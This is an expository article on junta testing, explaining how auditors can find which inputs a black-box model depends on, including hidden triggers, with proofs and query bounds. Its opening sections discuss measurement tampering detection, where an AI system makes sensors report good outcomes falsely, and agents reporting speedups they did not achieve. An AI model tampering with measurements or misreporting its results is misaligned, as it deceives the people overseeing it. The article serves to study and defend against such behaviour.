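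The two weaker results may both have occurred because conflicting measurements are poor evidence of tampering in those datasets. A program that is wrong but doesn't tamper with the tests can also pass some and fail others. The tampering probe failed for a different reason on a version of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find signs of interference. It apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred. The examples were fixed in advance, so the detectors weren't tested against an AI system trying to evade them, which would presumably be harder to catch.

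### Work since 2023

Follow-up has been limited. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, members of the benchmark team connected the problem to research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, and argued that tampering detection is more likely to succeed than work on the general problem. A reader's review under the LessWrong announcement, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, regretted that the benchmark paper had only two citations at the time. The reviewer also doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. That objection seems serious to me, because the most successful method needs several measurements that can contradict each other.

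*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains two classifiers that must agree on the trusted data, then pushes them to disagree more confidently on the untrusted examples where they already disagree most. Ideally, one learns to predict the measurements and the other the outcome. In these datasets nobody needs to tamper when the outcome is good, so when the two disagree, the outcome classifier should be the one that answers "no".

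ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering probe's score on the diamonds without using any untrusted measurements. On the stories, it beat the simple baselines by a wide margin but did not beat the probe. When Daniels and colleagues reran the probe, it scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they quote from 2023. They suspect that small differences in how they trained the underlying model explain the gap, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

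Another approach is to keep the AI system from influencing the measurement. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) does this for AI agents that tune the software used to run language models, where an agent could report a speedup without achieving one. It calls for a measurement procedure fixed in code, a system design that prevents cheating without relying on reviewers, and checks against numbers the agent cannot influence, which serve the same purpose as a tank sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with.

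## How can a few relevant inputs be found among thousands?

A tester with no particular sensor in mind can start from any two inputs that give different outputs. At least one of the features that differ between them must be relevant, and a binary search over those features finds a relevant one in about log₂ n queries. Blais, who built a junta test on this observation, credits it to Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone's *Learning in the Presence of Finitely or Infinitely Many Irrelevant Attributes* (1991).

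### Searching between two inputs

The search uses hybrids, which copy some features from one input and the rest from the other. Beame (2014), in *Property Testing of Functions, Junta Testing*, describes them as points on a path from the first input to the second, where each step switches one differing feature to its value in the second input. The output is different at the two ends, so it must change at some step, and the feature switched at that step is relevant. The tester queries the midpoint instead of every step. If the output there is the same as at the start, it must change in the second half of the path. Otherwise it must change in the first half.

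Suppose a model takes eight input bits and outputs 1 only if bits 3 and 6 are both 1. The tester doesn't know this, but has seen the model output 0 for 00000000 and 1 for 11111111.

| Query | Hybrid | Output | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11110000 | 0 | Bits 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 11111100 | 1 | Bits 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 11111000 | 0 | Bit 6 |

The inputs 11111000 and 11111100 differ only in bit 6 and give different outputs, so bit 6 is relevant. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls two such inputs a distinguishing pair. If the tester had switched the bits from right to left, the search would have ended at bit 3 instead. The output may change several times along the path, but the search always ends at one of the changes.

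With 1,000 bits the search takes at most 10 queries, and with a million it takes 20. Finding two inputs with different outputs to start the search can be much harder. If a model outputs 0 unless twenty of its 1,000 input bits match a trigger, a tester who draws inputs at random needs about a million queries to see a 1. From that input, the tester can find all twenty trigger bits with a little over 200 more queries by repeating the search while keeping the bits already found at their trigger values.

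### The first junta tests

In 2004, Eldar Fischer and four colleagues showed that the number of queries in a junta test need not grow with n. Blais describes their simplest test, which randomly divides the inputs into about k² buckets and runs the paired test about k²/ε times on each bucket. The test accepts if at most k buckets show a change. A k-junta always passes, because its relevant inputs occupy at most k buckets.

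In the running example (k = 10, ε = 0.05), the test uses about 100 buckets with 2,000 pairs each, or 400,000 queries, before counting constants and logarithmic factors. It needs so many pairs because a function far from every k-junta may spread its influence thinly. Fischer and colleagues could guarantee only that at least k+1 buckets have an influence on the order of ε/k² (0.0005 here). They reduced the total to roughly k²/ε queries by testing carefully chosen groups of buckets together.

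An earlier test for 1-juntas used a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. It relied on special algebraic properties of functions that copy a single bit, so it did not extend to larger k.

### Blais's test, step by step

Blais avoids testing the buckets one by one. The 2009 test redraws all the unexplained inputs at once and runs a binary search only when the output changes:

1. Assign each input at random to one of s parts, and mark every part as open.
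2. Draw a random input x. Make a second input y by redrawing every feature in the open parts and copying the rest from x.
3. Query both. If the outputs agree, start a new round at step 2.
4. If they differ, run the binary search between x and y, switching whole parts instead of single features. The search ends at a part that contains a relevant input. Close that part.
5. Reject if k+1 parts are now closed. Otherwise start a new round.
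6. Accept after 12(k+1)/ε rounds without a rejection.

Closing a part keeps its features the same in x and y, so the test cannot find that part again.

The test never rejects a k-junta. Every closed part contains at least one relevant input and the parts don't overlap, so k+1 closed parts require at least k+1 relevant inputs. Computer scientists call this one-sided error, because the test can make a mistake only when it accepts.

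The test usually rejects functions that are far from k-juntas. In the simplest case, where each part contains a single input, the link between distance and influence described earlier implies that each round finds a new relevant input with probability at least ε until the test has found k+1 of them.

Closing a part that contains several inputs also removes inputs that the search did not single out, and these might carry much of the remaining influence. Blais proves that if there are enough parts, then with probability at least 5/6 over the random assignment, the inputs outside any k parts still have an influence of at least ε/2. Finding k+1 parts then takes at most 2(k+1)/ε rounds on average. The test runs for six times that many rounds, so by Markov's inequality it fails to find k+1 parts with probability at most 1/6. The probability of accepting a function it should reject is therefore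 at most 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

The proof splits f into components, one for each set of inputs, that capture the effect of exactly that combination. Each component has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The influence of a group of inputs equals the total weight of the components that involve at least one of them. Closing k parts can therefore hide too much influence only if those parts entirely contain components with a large total weight. Blais shows that this rarely happens, by considering three cases:

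- **Components with more than 2k inputs.** The random assignment almost always scatters these inputs over more than k parts.
- **Inputs with a large influence through smaller components.** There are few of these inputs, so with enough parts no two are likely to share one. Any k parts then contain at most k of them.
- **Inputs with a small influence through smaller components.** The random assignment spreads these so evenly that no part receives much of their total influence.

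### How many queries does the test take?

Each round uses two queries to compare x and y, and all the rounds together use at most 24(k+1)/ε queries. The test also runs at most k+1 binary searches of about log₂ s queries each. Since s depends only on k and ε, the overall number of queries is O(k log k + k/ε) and doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

In the running example, the comparisons take at most 24 × 11/0.05 = 5,280 queries. But the proof requires 10²⁰k⁹/ε⁵ parts, or about 3 × 10³⁵, so nearly all of them would be empty for a model with 1,000 inputs. Beame thinks the huge constants are probably artifacts of the proof. Searching the inputs directly is simpler and takes at most 10 queries per search, or 110 for all eleven. With a million inputs, the searches would take only 220.

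A direct search also needs fewer rounds. When the tester closes single inputs, the remaining influence is at least 0.05 instead of 0.025, so each round finds a new relevant input with probability at least 0.05. With 340 rounds, the chance of finding eleven is at least 95%. This takes 680 queries for the comparisons and up to 110 for the searches, or at most 790 in total.

The test rejects many models much sooner. For example, if a model outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of eleven particular inputs are 1, its outputs on x and y differ in half of all rounds until the test has found all eleven. The test needs about 44 comparison queries on average to reject this model, plus the 110 for searching. By contrast, running 59 pairs on each of the 1,000 inputs separately would take 118,000 queries.

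### What does each verdict tell an auditor?

A rejection gives the auditor evidence: k+1 separate groups of inputs and, for each group, a pair of queries that differ only within that group and give different outputs. In the running example, anyone can confirm the result with 22 queries, assuming the model is deterministic. The evidence doesn't depend on how the tester chose the inputs.

A rejection doesn't show that the model is far from a k-junta or that each group has much influence, since one of the pairs might be a rare coincidence. To find out how often a group matters, an auditor can run the paired test on it.

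The test can wrongly accept a model. With Blais's parameters, a model at distance 0.05 or more from every 10-junta passes with probability at most 1/3. Rejections are never wrong, so the auditor can run the test three times and reject the model if any run rejects it, which reduces this probability to at most 1 in 27. The eleven-bit trigger model described earlier is closer than 0.05 to a 10-junta and will almost always pass, because its output would change in about three of Blais's 2,640 rounds and rejection requires eleven changes.

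Even so, those three changes may be the most useful result of the audit, because they identify up to three trigger bits and each binary search also produces an input that activates the trigger. The auditor should therefore read the list of inputs found, whatever the verdict.

### Permitted inputs and whole sensors

If an engineer has a list of permitted inputs, the only change to the test is to mark those inputs as closed from the start. Each round then redraws only the unlisted inputs.

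Suppose the controller is allowed to use the ten bits of one sensor, and the other 990 bits are suspect. If the suspect bits have a combined influence of at least 0.05, then 59 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing a change, and ten more queries identify one of the bits responsible. If the controller should not use any suspect bits, the engineer can stop there. If up to k are acceptable, the engineer can continue until the test has found k+1.

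Treating each sensor as a single input can also help. Blais's result covers features with any finite number of values, so a ten-bit reading can count as one feature with 1,024 values. The controller then has 100 inputs, and k = 1 tests whether it depends on just one sensor. Blais's formula gives 960 comparison queries, plus about 14 for the searches. With direct searching, 95 rounds (190 comparison queries) give at least a 95% chance of detecting a model at distance 0.05 or more. Testing individual bits with k = 10 would take more queries and be harder to interpret, because a controller could pass by using one bit from each of ten sensors.

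For the credit model described earlier, the worrying result is a rejection, which comes with proof. A flight controller should use at least two sensors, so the worrying result there is acceptance with k = 1, which is less certain. A rejection would prove that two sensors can affect the output, but not that the second is an effective backup.

### Inputs from an unknown distribution

Blais's analysis requires the features to be independent, though they need not be fair bits. Distribution-free testing drops this requirement. It defines the distance between two functions as the probability that they differ on an input drawn from an unknown distribution D. The tester can draw samples from D, for example from a log of normal operation, and can also query any input it chooses.

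Chen and colleagues give a simple test. Each round starts from a sample and flips a random half of the inputs not yet found to be relevant. If the output changes, a binary search finds a relevant input. The test runs for 8(k+1)/ε rounds, which is 1,760 in the running example. Those rounds take 3,520 queries, and the searches add up to 110 more.

*Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Bshouty, 2020) gives a short argument for why this works. If the tester has found at most k inputs and replaces all the others with fixed values, such as zeros, the output depends only on the inputs found, so the resulting function is a k-junta. If f is ε-far from every k-junta, this replacement must change the output on at least a fraction ε of the samples. The same is true on average if the tester draws the replacement values at random. So the 340 rounds calculated for independent fair bits are also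 enough here, whatever the distribution D.

Only the starting input has to be realistic. As with marginal redrawing, the hybrids may combine readings that never occur together, so some of the inputs found may matter only outside normal use.

Removing the dependence on n is harder here. A search over parts finds which part contains a relevant input but doesn't identify the input, so the tester doesn't know which one to hold fixed. Chen and colleagues split each part at random into two halves, use more queries to find which half contains the relevant input, and change only the other half. Their full test takes roughly k²/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and never rejects a k-junta.

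Bshouty's test reduces the number of queries to O((k/ε) log(k/ε)). It divides the inputs into 2k² parts, and can wrongly reject a k-junta if two relevant inputs fall into the same part. In the running example there are 200 parts, and the chance of this is at most 22.5%. The constants are also large enough that, if the earlier stages find ten parts, the last stage of the published procedure takes over 100,000 queries, far more than the simple test.

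All these tests rely on binary search, so they are adaptive. Chen and colleagues proved that a non-adaptive distribution-free test needs on the order of at least 2^(k/3) queries, even at a distance of 1/3. Their proof requires n to be at least 200 times k, so it doesn't cover the running example. For k = 60 and n = 12,000, the bound is on the order of a million queries, while the simple adaptive test takes about 3,800. An older non-adaptive test takes on the order of 2^k/ε queries.

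The proof compares two kinds of model. One is a random k-junta, whose k relevant inputs divide all possible points into 2^k sections with one output each. The other starts from the same junta but picks a new random output for each point in the support of D, which nearby points in the same section share. To tell the models apart, a tester must find two points in the same section with different outputs. Random samples rarely share a section until there are about 2^(k/2) of them. A query close to a sample gets the same output if it stays in the section, while a distant query almost always leaves the section because it changes a relevant input. Only an adaptive tester, which chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, can use those answers to learn which inputs to hold fixed. When the inputs are independent fair bits, adaptivity reduces the number of queries much less.

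### Finding combinations of words in a prompt

Explanation methods for language models address a related problem, which is to find the words in a single prompt that determine the response, alone or in combination. The tester can keep or mask each word, so a prompt of n words gives a function of n binary inputs, which have 2^n possible combinations.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Scoring each word separately misses the double negative, because "never" and "fails" have their effect together. Checking every combination of up to d words soon becomes impractical, since a text of n words has about n^d of them. SPEX scales to around 1,000 words by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that most of those involve only a few words.

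SPEX represents the model's output as a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which depends on whether the number of masked words in a particular set is odd or even. Any k-junta of binary inputs has at most 2^k non-zero weights in this representation, although a function with few non-zero weights may still depend on many inputs. The method then finds the large weights without trying every set:

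1. It chooses masks for which the weights combine into 256 sums. If only a few weights are large, most of them end up in a sum with no other large weight.
2. It repeats the queries with the masking of certain words reversed. This flips the sign of a weight if its set contains an odd number of those words.
3. It treats the pattern of signs as a coded message that identifies the words in the set, and uses an error-correcting code to read it even if the outputs are noisy.

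SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, estimates how much each important combination of inputs contributes to the output. It uses three random sets of masks, with about 5 log₂ n versions of each for n inputs, which comes to about 38,000 queries for 1,000 words. This is far more than a junta test needs, because a junta test only finds the relevant inputs. The tester can run all the queries in parallel because the method is non-adaptive. SPEX can fail if the output doesn't depend mainly on a few combinations.

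In one experiment, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true or false that "You should not pull the lever". A method that scores words separately attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a combination of four words that contributed to the error, made up of both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to almost zero. The combination acted much like a trigger, although nobody had planted it.

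Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries about tenfold. They noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. Their method masks words at random, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. They tested it with 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n queries for n features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. In an experiment on 96 internal components of a language model, 5,000 queries took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor, because each query scored the model on a whole set of questions.

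The decision trees do worse when a combination of inputs matters but its smaller subsets don't. Parity is an extreme case, because knowing any ten of eleven relevant bits does not help to predict the output. A method that builds up from smaller combinations therefore has nothing to start from, while Blais's test finds all eleven bits easily.

A newer method, ProxySHAP, also uses decision trees but calculates the effects of feature combinations from them much faster, which allows deeper trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. Thies and colleagues used 2,048 queries to explain how a model matched an image with a caption. ProxySHAP can also estimate and correct the difference between the trees and the real model, but this correction becomes noisier as the number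 of features grows, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

None of these methods can discover a trigger that is missing from the prompt, since masking only removes words. They can also miss a long trigger that is present. If a tester masks each word with probability 1/2, a four-word trigger survives in one query out of 16, but a twenty-word trigger survives in only about one in a million. If the full prompt produces a suspicious output and a fully masked copy doesn't, a binary search between the two can find a word that affects the output with far fewer queries, at most ten more for a 1,000-word prompt.

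## What is the smallest number of queries that could be enough?

A direct version of Blais's junta test needs at most 790 queries in the running example (k = 10, ε = 0.05). A better test might need far fewer. Lower bounds limit the possible improvement by proving that every test with fewer than a certain number of queries fails on some model. For exact juntas, these bounds are close to the number of queries existing tests use. Tests that must also accept models close to a junta would be more useful for real systems, but they can take far more queries.

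### How to prove that no test can do better

A lower-bound proof usually describes two families of functions, one in which every function has the property and another in which almost all are far from having it. Suppose we choose a family by coin toss, pick a random function from it, and ask the tester which family it came from. If no tester can answer reliably with q queries, then q queries are not enough to test for the property.

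The tester may also choose queries at random. By Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, it is still enough to show that every deterministic test is right less than 2/3 of the time on average over the two families. Running a randomised test amounts to picking one deterministic test at random from a collection. If the randomised test is right with probability at least 2/3 on every function, it is also right at least 2/3 of the time on average over the two families, so at least one deterministic test in the collection must do as well.

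Chockler and Gutfreund used this approach in 2004 to prove that a junta test needs on the order of k queries, written Ω(k). As Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*, describe it, they compared k-juntas with random functions of k+1 inputs. The comparison leads to a short proof for k = 10. Take eleven of the model's inputs, ignore the rest, and build the two families as follows:

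- **Far family:** toss a fair coin for each of the 2,048 possible settings of the eleven bits, and use the results as the outputs.
- **Junta family:** secretly pick one of the eleven bits at random. Toss a coin for each setting of the other ten, and use the result whether the secret bit is 0 or 1.

Every function in the junta family depends on at most ten inputs. Functions in the far family are almost never close to a function of that kind. To make one independent of a given bit, one has to change an output in every pair of settings that differ only in that bit but give different outputs. About half of the 1,024 pairs give different outputs, so about 512 of the 2,048 outputs must change, which is a distance of about 0.25. For the distance to fall below 0.05, the number of such pairs would have to be more than 25 standard deviations below average.

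In the far family, the answer to each new query is a fair coin toss. The same is true in the junta family, unless the tester has already queried a setting that differs from the new one only in the secret bit, in which case the two answers must match. Until the tester queries such a pair, the answers carry no information about the family or the secret bit, so choosing queries adaptively does not help.

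A set of q queries can check at most q-1 of the eleven bits. For each bit they check, we draw one line between two queries that differ only in that bit. These lines cannot form a loop. A walk around a loop would return every bit to its starting value, so it would have to cross at least two lines for the same bit, but each bit has only one. Without loops, q points have at most q-1 lines between them. The chance that the checked bits include the secret one is therefore at most (q-1)/11.

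This is also the largest possible difference in the test's probability of accepting between the two families. A valid test accepts juntas with probability at least 2/3 and far functions with probability at most 1/3, so it needs a difference of at least 1/3. Therefore q-1 must be at least 11/3, and the test needs at least five queries. For general k, the same argument gives a minimum of roughly k/3 queries.

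The proof depends only on how much q answers can reveal, so the bound holds even for a tester with unlimited time and memory. Like the other query bounds below, it does not rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. It applies only to black-box access, since a tester who could read the model's weights might find the secret bit immediately. It is also a worst-case bound, and many models are easier to test than a random function.

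### Lower bounds for exact juntas

Every test also needs enough queries to detect rare deviations. Suppose one model always outputs 0 and another outputs 1 on a random 5% of inputs. The second model is at a distance of about 0.05 from every 10-junta. Seven queries to it all return 0 about 70% of the time, so the chance of acceptance can differ between the two models by only about 0.30, less than the required 1/3. The test therefore needs at least eight queries. In general, this minimum is on the order of 1/ε.

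Blais's test never rejects a 10-junta, and any test with that guarantee needs at least 12 queries before it can reject. Ten inputs are enough to distinguish any eleven different queries, because we can start with all eleven in one group and repeatedly choose an input whose value splits a group, adding at least one group each time. Some function of those ten inputs then gives exactly the answers the tester saw, so a test with this guarantee can't reject after only eleven queries. The evidence described earlier consists of eleven pairs, or 22 queries, which is less than twice the minimum.

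The test also uses about log k queries to locate each relevant part, and for nine years nobody knew whether a better search could avoid this. Sağlam (2018) proved in *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* that no search can, because even adaptive tests need on the order of k log k queries.

The proof uses a junta test to solve a problem about comparing lists. Two people each hold a long list of bits and want to know whether their lists differ in at most k places or in k+2. Let f(x) be 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the places where the lists differ. Neither person knows f, but each can count the ones of x in the places where their own list has a 1 and tell the other whether the count is odd. f(x) is 1 when exactly one of the two counts is odd, so they can run a junta test on f by exchanging two bits per query. If the lists differ in at most k places,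 f is a k-junta, and if they differ in k+2, f is at distance 1/2 from every k-junta. Sağlam used an inequality about how heat spreads through a network to show that this comparison takes on the order of k log k bits if the lists are long enough.

Non-adaptive tests need more queries, about k^(3/2)/ε if we ignore logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2017, and the number matches a test that Blais published in 2008. The 2017 proof uses two families of functions. In both, a hidden group of inputs works like an address, and each setting of the address selects a separate random function of a few other inputs. The families differ slightly in how many of these other inputs they use.

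A non-adaptive tester doesn't know which inputs form the address. Two queries that differ in more than a few places almost always have different addresses, so their answers come from unrelated functions. The tester can therefore only compare nearly identical queries, which checks a few inputs at a time. An input that is in use affects the answer in only about an ε/√k fraction of these checks, so detecting it takes on the order of √k/ε queries. The tester has to do this for roughly k inputs to notice that one family uses slightly more of them.

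In the running example, k^(3/2)/ε is about 630, while the bound for Blais's adaptive test, k log k + k/ε, is about 230. Both figures omit constant factors. When ε is fixed, adaptivity reduces the number of queries by a factor of at most about √k, far less than the exponential reduction described earlier for inputs from an unknown distribution.

### Does k have to multiply 1/ε?

For a fixed distance ε, the smallest number of queries that is enough for an adaptive test is k log k, up to a constant factor. When ε is small, the k/ε term in Blais's test dominates, and it is less clear whether that many queries are needed. Chen and Patel (2023) state in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* that about k/ε queries are both necessary and sufficient. That cannot be true for every ε, because Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent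 Threshold*, found a test that uses O(k·2^k + 1/ε) queries. Once ε is below 1/(k·2^k), this test uses on the order of 1/ε queries, and no test can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

The test uses the fact that each relevant input in an exact k-junta must change the output for at least one of the 2^(k-1) settings of the other relevant inputs. Each relevant input therefore affects the output in at least a 1/2^(k-1) fraction of cases, so the test can find the relevant inputs and learn the junta's whole table of outputs with a number of queries that does not depend on ε. It then checks the model against the table at about 1/ε points.

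However, the tester knows only which block contains each relevant input. Finding the table's prediction at a point therefore takes extra queries for every block, and earlier methods made these queries separately for each point. Bshouty and Haddad make them for only about log(1/ε) random points, then add these points together bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, to produce about 1/ε new ones. A relevant input's value in a sum is the sum of its values in the original points, so the tester can calculate the prediction without more queries. The new points are not fully independent, but any two are, which is enough for the check to work.

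For k = 10, the threshold is about 0.0001, so the new test does not help at a distance of 0.05. At a distance of one in a million, k/ε is 10 million, while k·2^k + 1/ε is just over 1 million, again ignoring constant factors. Bshouty and Haddad prove similar results for other classes, including decision trees of limited size.

### Why real models call for a tolerant test

Real models often use a few inputs heavily and the rest slightly. Suppose a controller relies mainly on the ten bits of one sensor, and the other 990 bits together have an influence of 0.02. The direct version of Blais's test would almost certainly reject this controller, even though an engineer might reasonably call it a one-sensor controller. After the test finds the ten main bits, one more relevant bit is enough for it to reject, and the probability of finding one in 300 further rounds is above 99%.

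This verdict is allowed, since the controller is neither a 10-junta nor at distance 0.05 from all of them. But as Chen and Patel point out, the standard tests reject as soon as they find more than k relevant inputs, however small their influence. A neural network typically gives every input at least a little weight, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from a rejection.

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testing in 2006 to deal with this. A tolerant test must accept any function within distance ε₁ of some k-junta and reject any function at least distance ε₂ from every k-junta. Finding eleven relevant inputs is no longer enough to reject a model, because a function close to a 10-junta can have hundreds. The tester has to estimate how far the model is from the nearest 10-junta.

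### From influence to distance

The estimate is fairly easy if the auditor already knows which set T of inputs should matter. The auditor then measures the influence of all the inputs outside T. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, state that the distance from the model to the nearest function of T alone is between a quarter of this influence and all of it. Their definition of influence includes a factor of two that the figures here leave out. Without that factor, the distance is between half and twice the influence, and the link between distance and influence described earlier lowers the upper limit to the influence itself.

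The lower limit depends on how often the model gives each of its two outputs. For a fixed setting of T, let r be the fraction of cases in which the model gives the less common output. The best function of T is wrong in exactly those cases. Redrawing the other inputs changes the model's output with probability 2r(1-r), which is at most 2r. Averaged over all settings of T, the influence (the probability that redrawing changes the output) is therefore at most twice the distance (the best function's error rate).

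For example, an influence of 0.08 is compatible with any distance from about 0.04 to 0.08. At the low end, a model might depart from its usual output 4.2% of the time for every setting of T. At the high end, a model's output might be completely predictable for 84% of the settings of T and evenly split for the other 16%. Redrawing changes the output equally often in both models, so the tester has to see how the outputs split within individual settings of T to tell them apart.

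Suppose a model should pass if it is within 0.02 of some function of the ten permitted bits and fail if it is at least 0.05 from every such function. The influence of the other bits is then at most 0.04 for a model that should pass and at least 0.05 for one that should fail. About 4,600 pairs of queries distinguish these cases with a 5% chance of error either way. This is far more than the 59 pairs needed to detect any dependence, but still feasible for most models.

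The problem is harder when T is unknown, but the tester can reuse the same answers for every possible set of ten inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 612,000 random queries are enough to estimate the model's distance from every function of ten inputs to within 0.025, with a probability of at least 2/3 that all the estimates are this accurate. That would separate models within 0.05 of a 10-junta (a function of at most ten inputs) from those at least 0.10 away. Comparing the answers with every set would still take an impractical amount of computing, and the number of queries grows roughly as 2^k, where k is the number of inputs in each set.

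### How many queries do tolerant tests need?

The table shows how the number of queries grows with k when the distances are fixed. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including those in the exponents.

| Test | Lower bound | Best known test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, adaptive | k | k |
| Exact, non-adaptive | k^(3/2) | k^(3/2) |
| Tolerant, non-adaptive | 2^(√k) | 2^(√k) |
| Tolerant, adaptive | a fixed power of k | 2^(k^(1/3)) |

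These are growth rates, so they cannot be used as estimates for small k. At k = 10, for example, 2^(√k) is only about 9.

*Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proved the non-adaptive lower bound for ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.2. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (Nadimpalli and Patel, 2024) gave a test whose number of queries matches that bound, and extended both results to smaller gaps between the two distances.

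The √k comes from a conflict between keeping T fixed and changing other inputs. The tester must do both between queries to see how the outputs split within one setting of T. A non-adaptive tester who doesn't know T can do this only by changing few inputs at a time, because changing d of the 2k inputs at random leaves T unchanged with probability at most about 2^-d.

But changing only a few inputs can mislead the tester. Suppose the model outputs the majority vote of its inputs. Its outputs split evenly overall, but around most starting points, a tester who changes far fewer than √k inputs always sees the same output. The tester has to look about √k changes away, a range that contains about 2^(√k) input settings, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Nadimpalli and Patel proved that looking this far is enough to estimate the split. The lower bound uses functions whose outputs split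 differently overall but look identical within any smaller range.

In *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) reduced the number of queries to about 2^(k^(1/3)) with an adaptive test. When k is large, this is fewer than any non-adaptive test needs. They found the method through a machine learning problem, learning a rule of the form "all of these conditions hold" from examples with some wrong labels. Both problems involve choosing a set of inputs that covers as much of a probability distribution as possible.

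Nobody knows whether this is close to the best possible. Tal and Yuan note that the question is open even if the test only has to distinguish a distance of 0.01 from one of 0.49. For that task, no one has found an adaptive test whose exponent is substantially smaller than k^(1/3), or proved that the number of queries must grow faster than any polynomial in k.

### A secret set instead of a secret bit

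The strongest general lower bound for adaptive tolerant tests is due to Chen and Patel. It extends the argument about eleven inputs by replacing the secret bit with a secret set J of ℓ bits, out of k+ℓ in total. At its core are two families:

- **Far family:** toss a coin for every output, as before.
- **Close family:** pick the set J at random. For each setting of the k bits outside J, toss coins for the 2^ℓ outputs, but toss them all again until the number of ones is odd.

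Suppose J contains two bits, so that each setting of the other bits has four possible outputs. In the close family, either one or three of these outputs are 1. A function that ignores J can therefore match three of the four, so the distance from a k-junta is at most 0.25. In the far family, the four outputs sometimes split two and two, and a function that ignores J can match only two of them. This raises the typical distance to about 0.31 when k is large.

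A tester can detect the odd-number rule only by querying all four outputs for some setting, because any three of them look like independent coin tosses. This requires two queries that differ in exactly the bits of J. The tester doesn't know J, so the chance that any pair of queries differs in exactly those bits is at most 1/C(k+ℓ, ℓ), where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ bits from k+ℓ. Since m queries form fewer than m²/2 pairs, m must be at least on the order of the square root of C(k+ℓ, ℓ). For fixed ℓ, this grows as k^(ℓ/2). As before, earlier answers don't help the tester choose later queries.

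A larger secret set is harder to find, but it also narrows the gap between the two families' distances. With three secret bits, the distances are about 0.344 and 0.363, and at k = 1,000 a tester needs more than 10,000 queries to distinguish the families. In general, the bound is k^Ω(log(1/(ε₂-ε₁))). If the gap stays fixed as k grows, this is only a fixed power of k. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the bound is k^Ω(log k), which eventually exceeds any polynomial. This result was the first proof that adaptive tolerant testing can be harder than exact testing by more than a polynomial factor for a natural property of Boolean functions.

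Quantum testers, which run the model on a superposition of many inputs, need fewer queries, but an auditor who can only send ordinary queries to a model can't use them. Bao, Gao and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing*, proved that exact testing takes on the order of √(k/ε) quantum queries. For tolerant testing, the algorithm in *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses on the order of k log k queries when ε₂ is more than four times ε₁ and both are fixed. In June 2026, Tal and Yuan proved that the advantage over adaptive classical testers can exceed any polynomial. When both distances are very close to 1/2, a quantum tester needs a number of queries polynomial in k, while an adaptive classical one needs k^Ω(log k).

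### Accepting a longer list of inputs

An auditor may not care whether a model depends on exactly ten inputs or on a few dozen. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) shows that a polynomial number of queries can then be enough. Its test accepts functions within ε₁ of a k-junta and must reject only those at least ε₂ away from every function of k′ inputs, where k′ is on the order of k/(ε₂-ε₁)². For k = 10 and a gap of 0.05, k′ is about 4,000 before constants. The running example has only 1,000 inputs, so the test would never have to reject anything. The result is useful only for models with many more inputs or for larger gaps.

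An earlier test by Blais and four colleagues allows a list only four times as long, but requires ε₂ to be 16 times ε₁. With ε₂ = 0.05, it accepts models within about 0.003 of a 10-junta and rejects those at least 0.05 from every 40-junta. If each sensor supplies ten bits, a controller that follows one sensor almost perfectly would pass. A controller is sure to fail only if it is at least 0.05 from every function of 40 bits, whichever sensors those bits come from. A controller that combines all the bits of two, three or four sensors could pass or fail, unless it is within about 0.003 of a 10-junta, in which case it would pass.

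The auditor can instead insist on ten inputs and accept less tolerance. Blais and colleagues give a second test with an adjustable setting ρ between 0 and 1. It tolerates a distance of ρε/16 and uses on the order of k log k/(ερ(1-ρ)^k) queries. In the running example, ignoring constant factors, ρ = 0.1 requires about 19,000 queries and gives a tolerance of only 0.0003. Raising ρ to 0.5 increases the tolerance to 0.0016 but requires about 1.4 million queries.

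To avoid this difficulty, the auditor has to let the list grow by at least a constant percentage. Chen and Patel proved that if the extra inputs are a shrinking fraction of k, as with a limit of k + √k, no test can work with a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/(ε₂-ε₁).

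## Why do tests miss rare triggers, and what makes such triggers easier to find?

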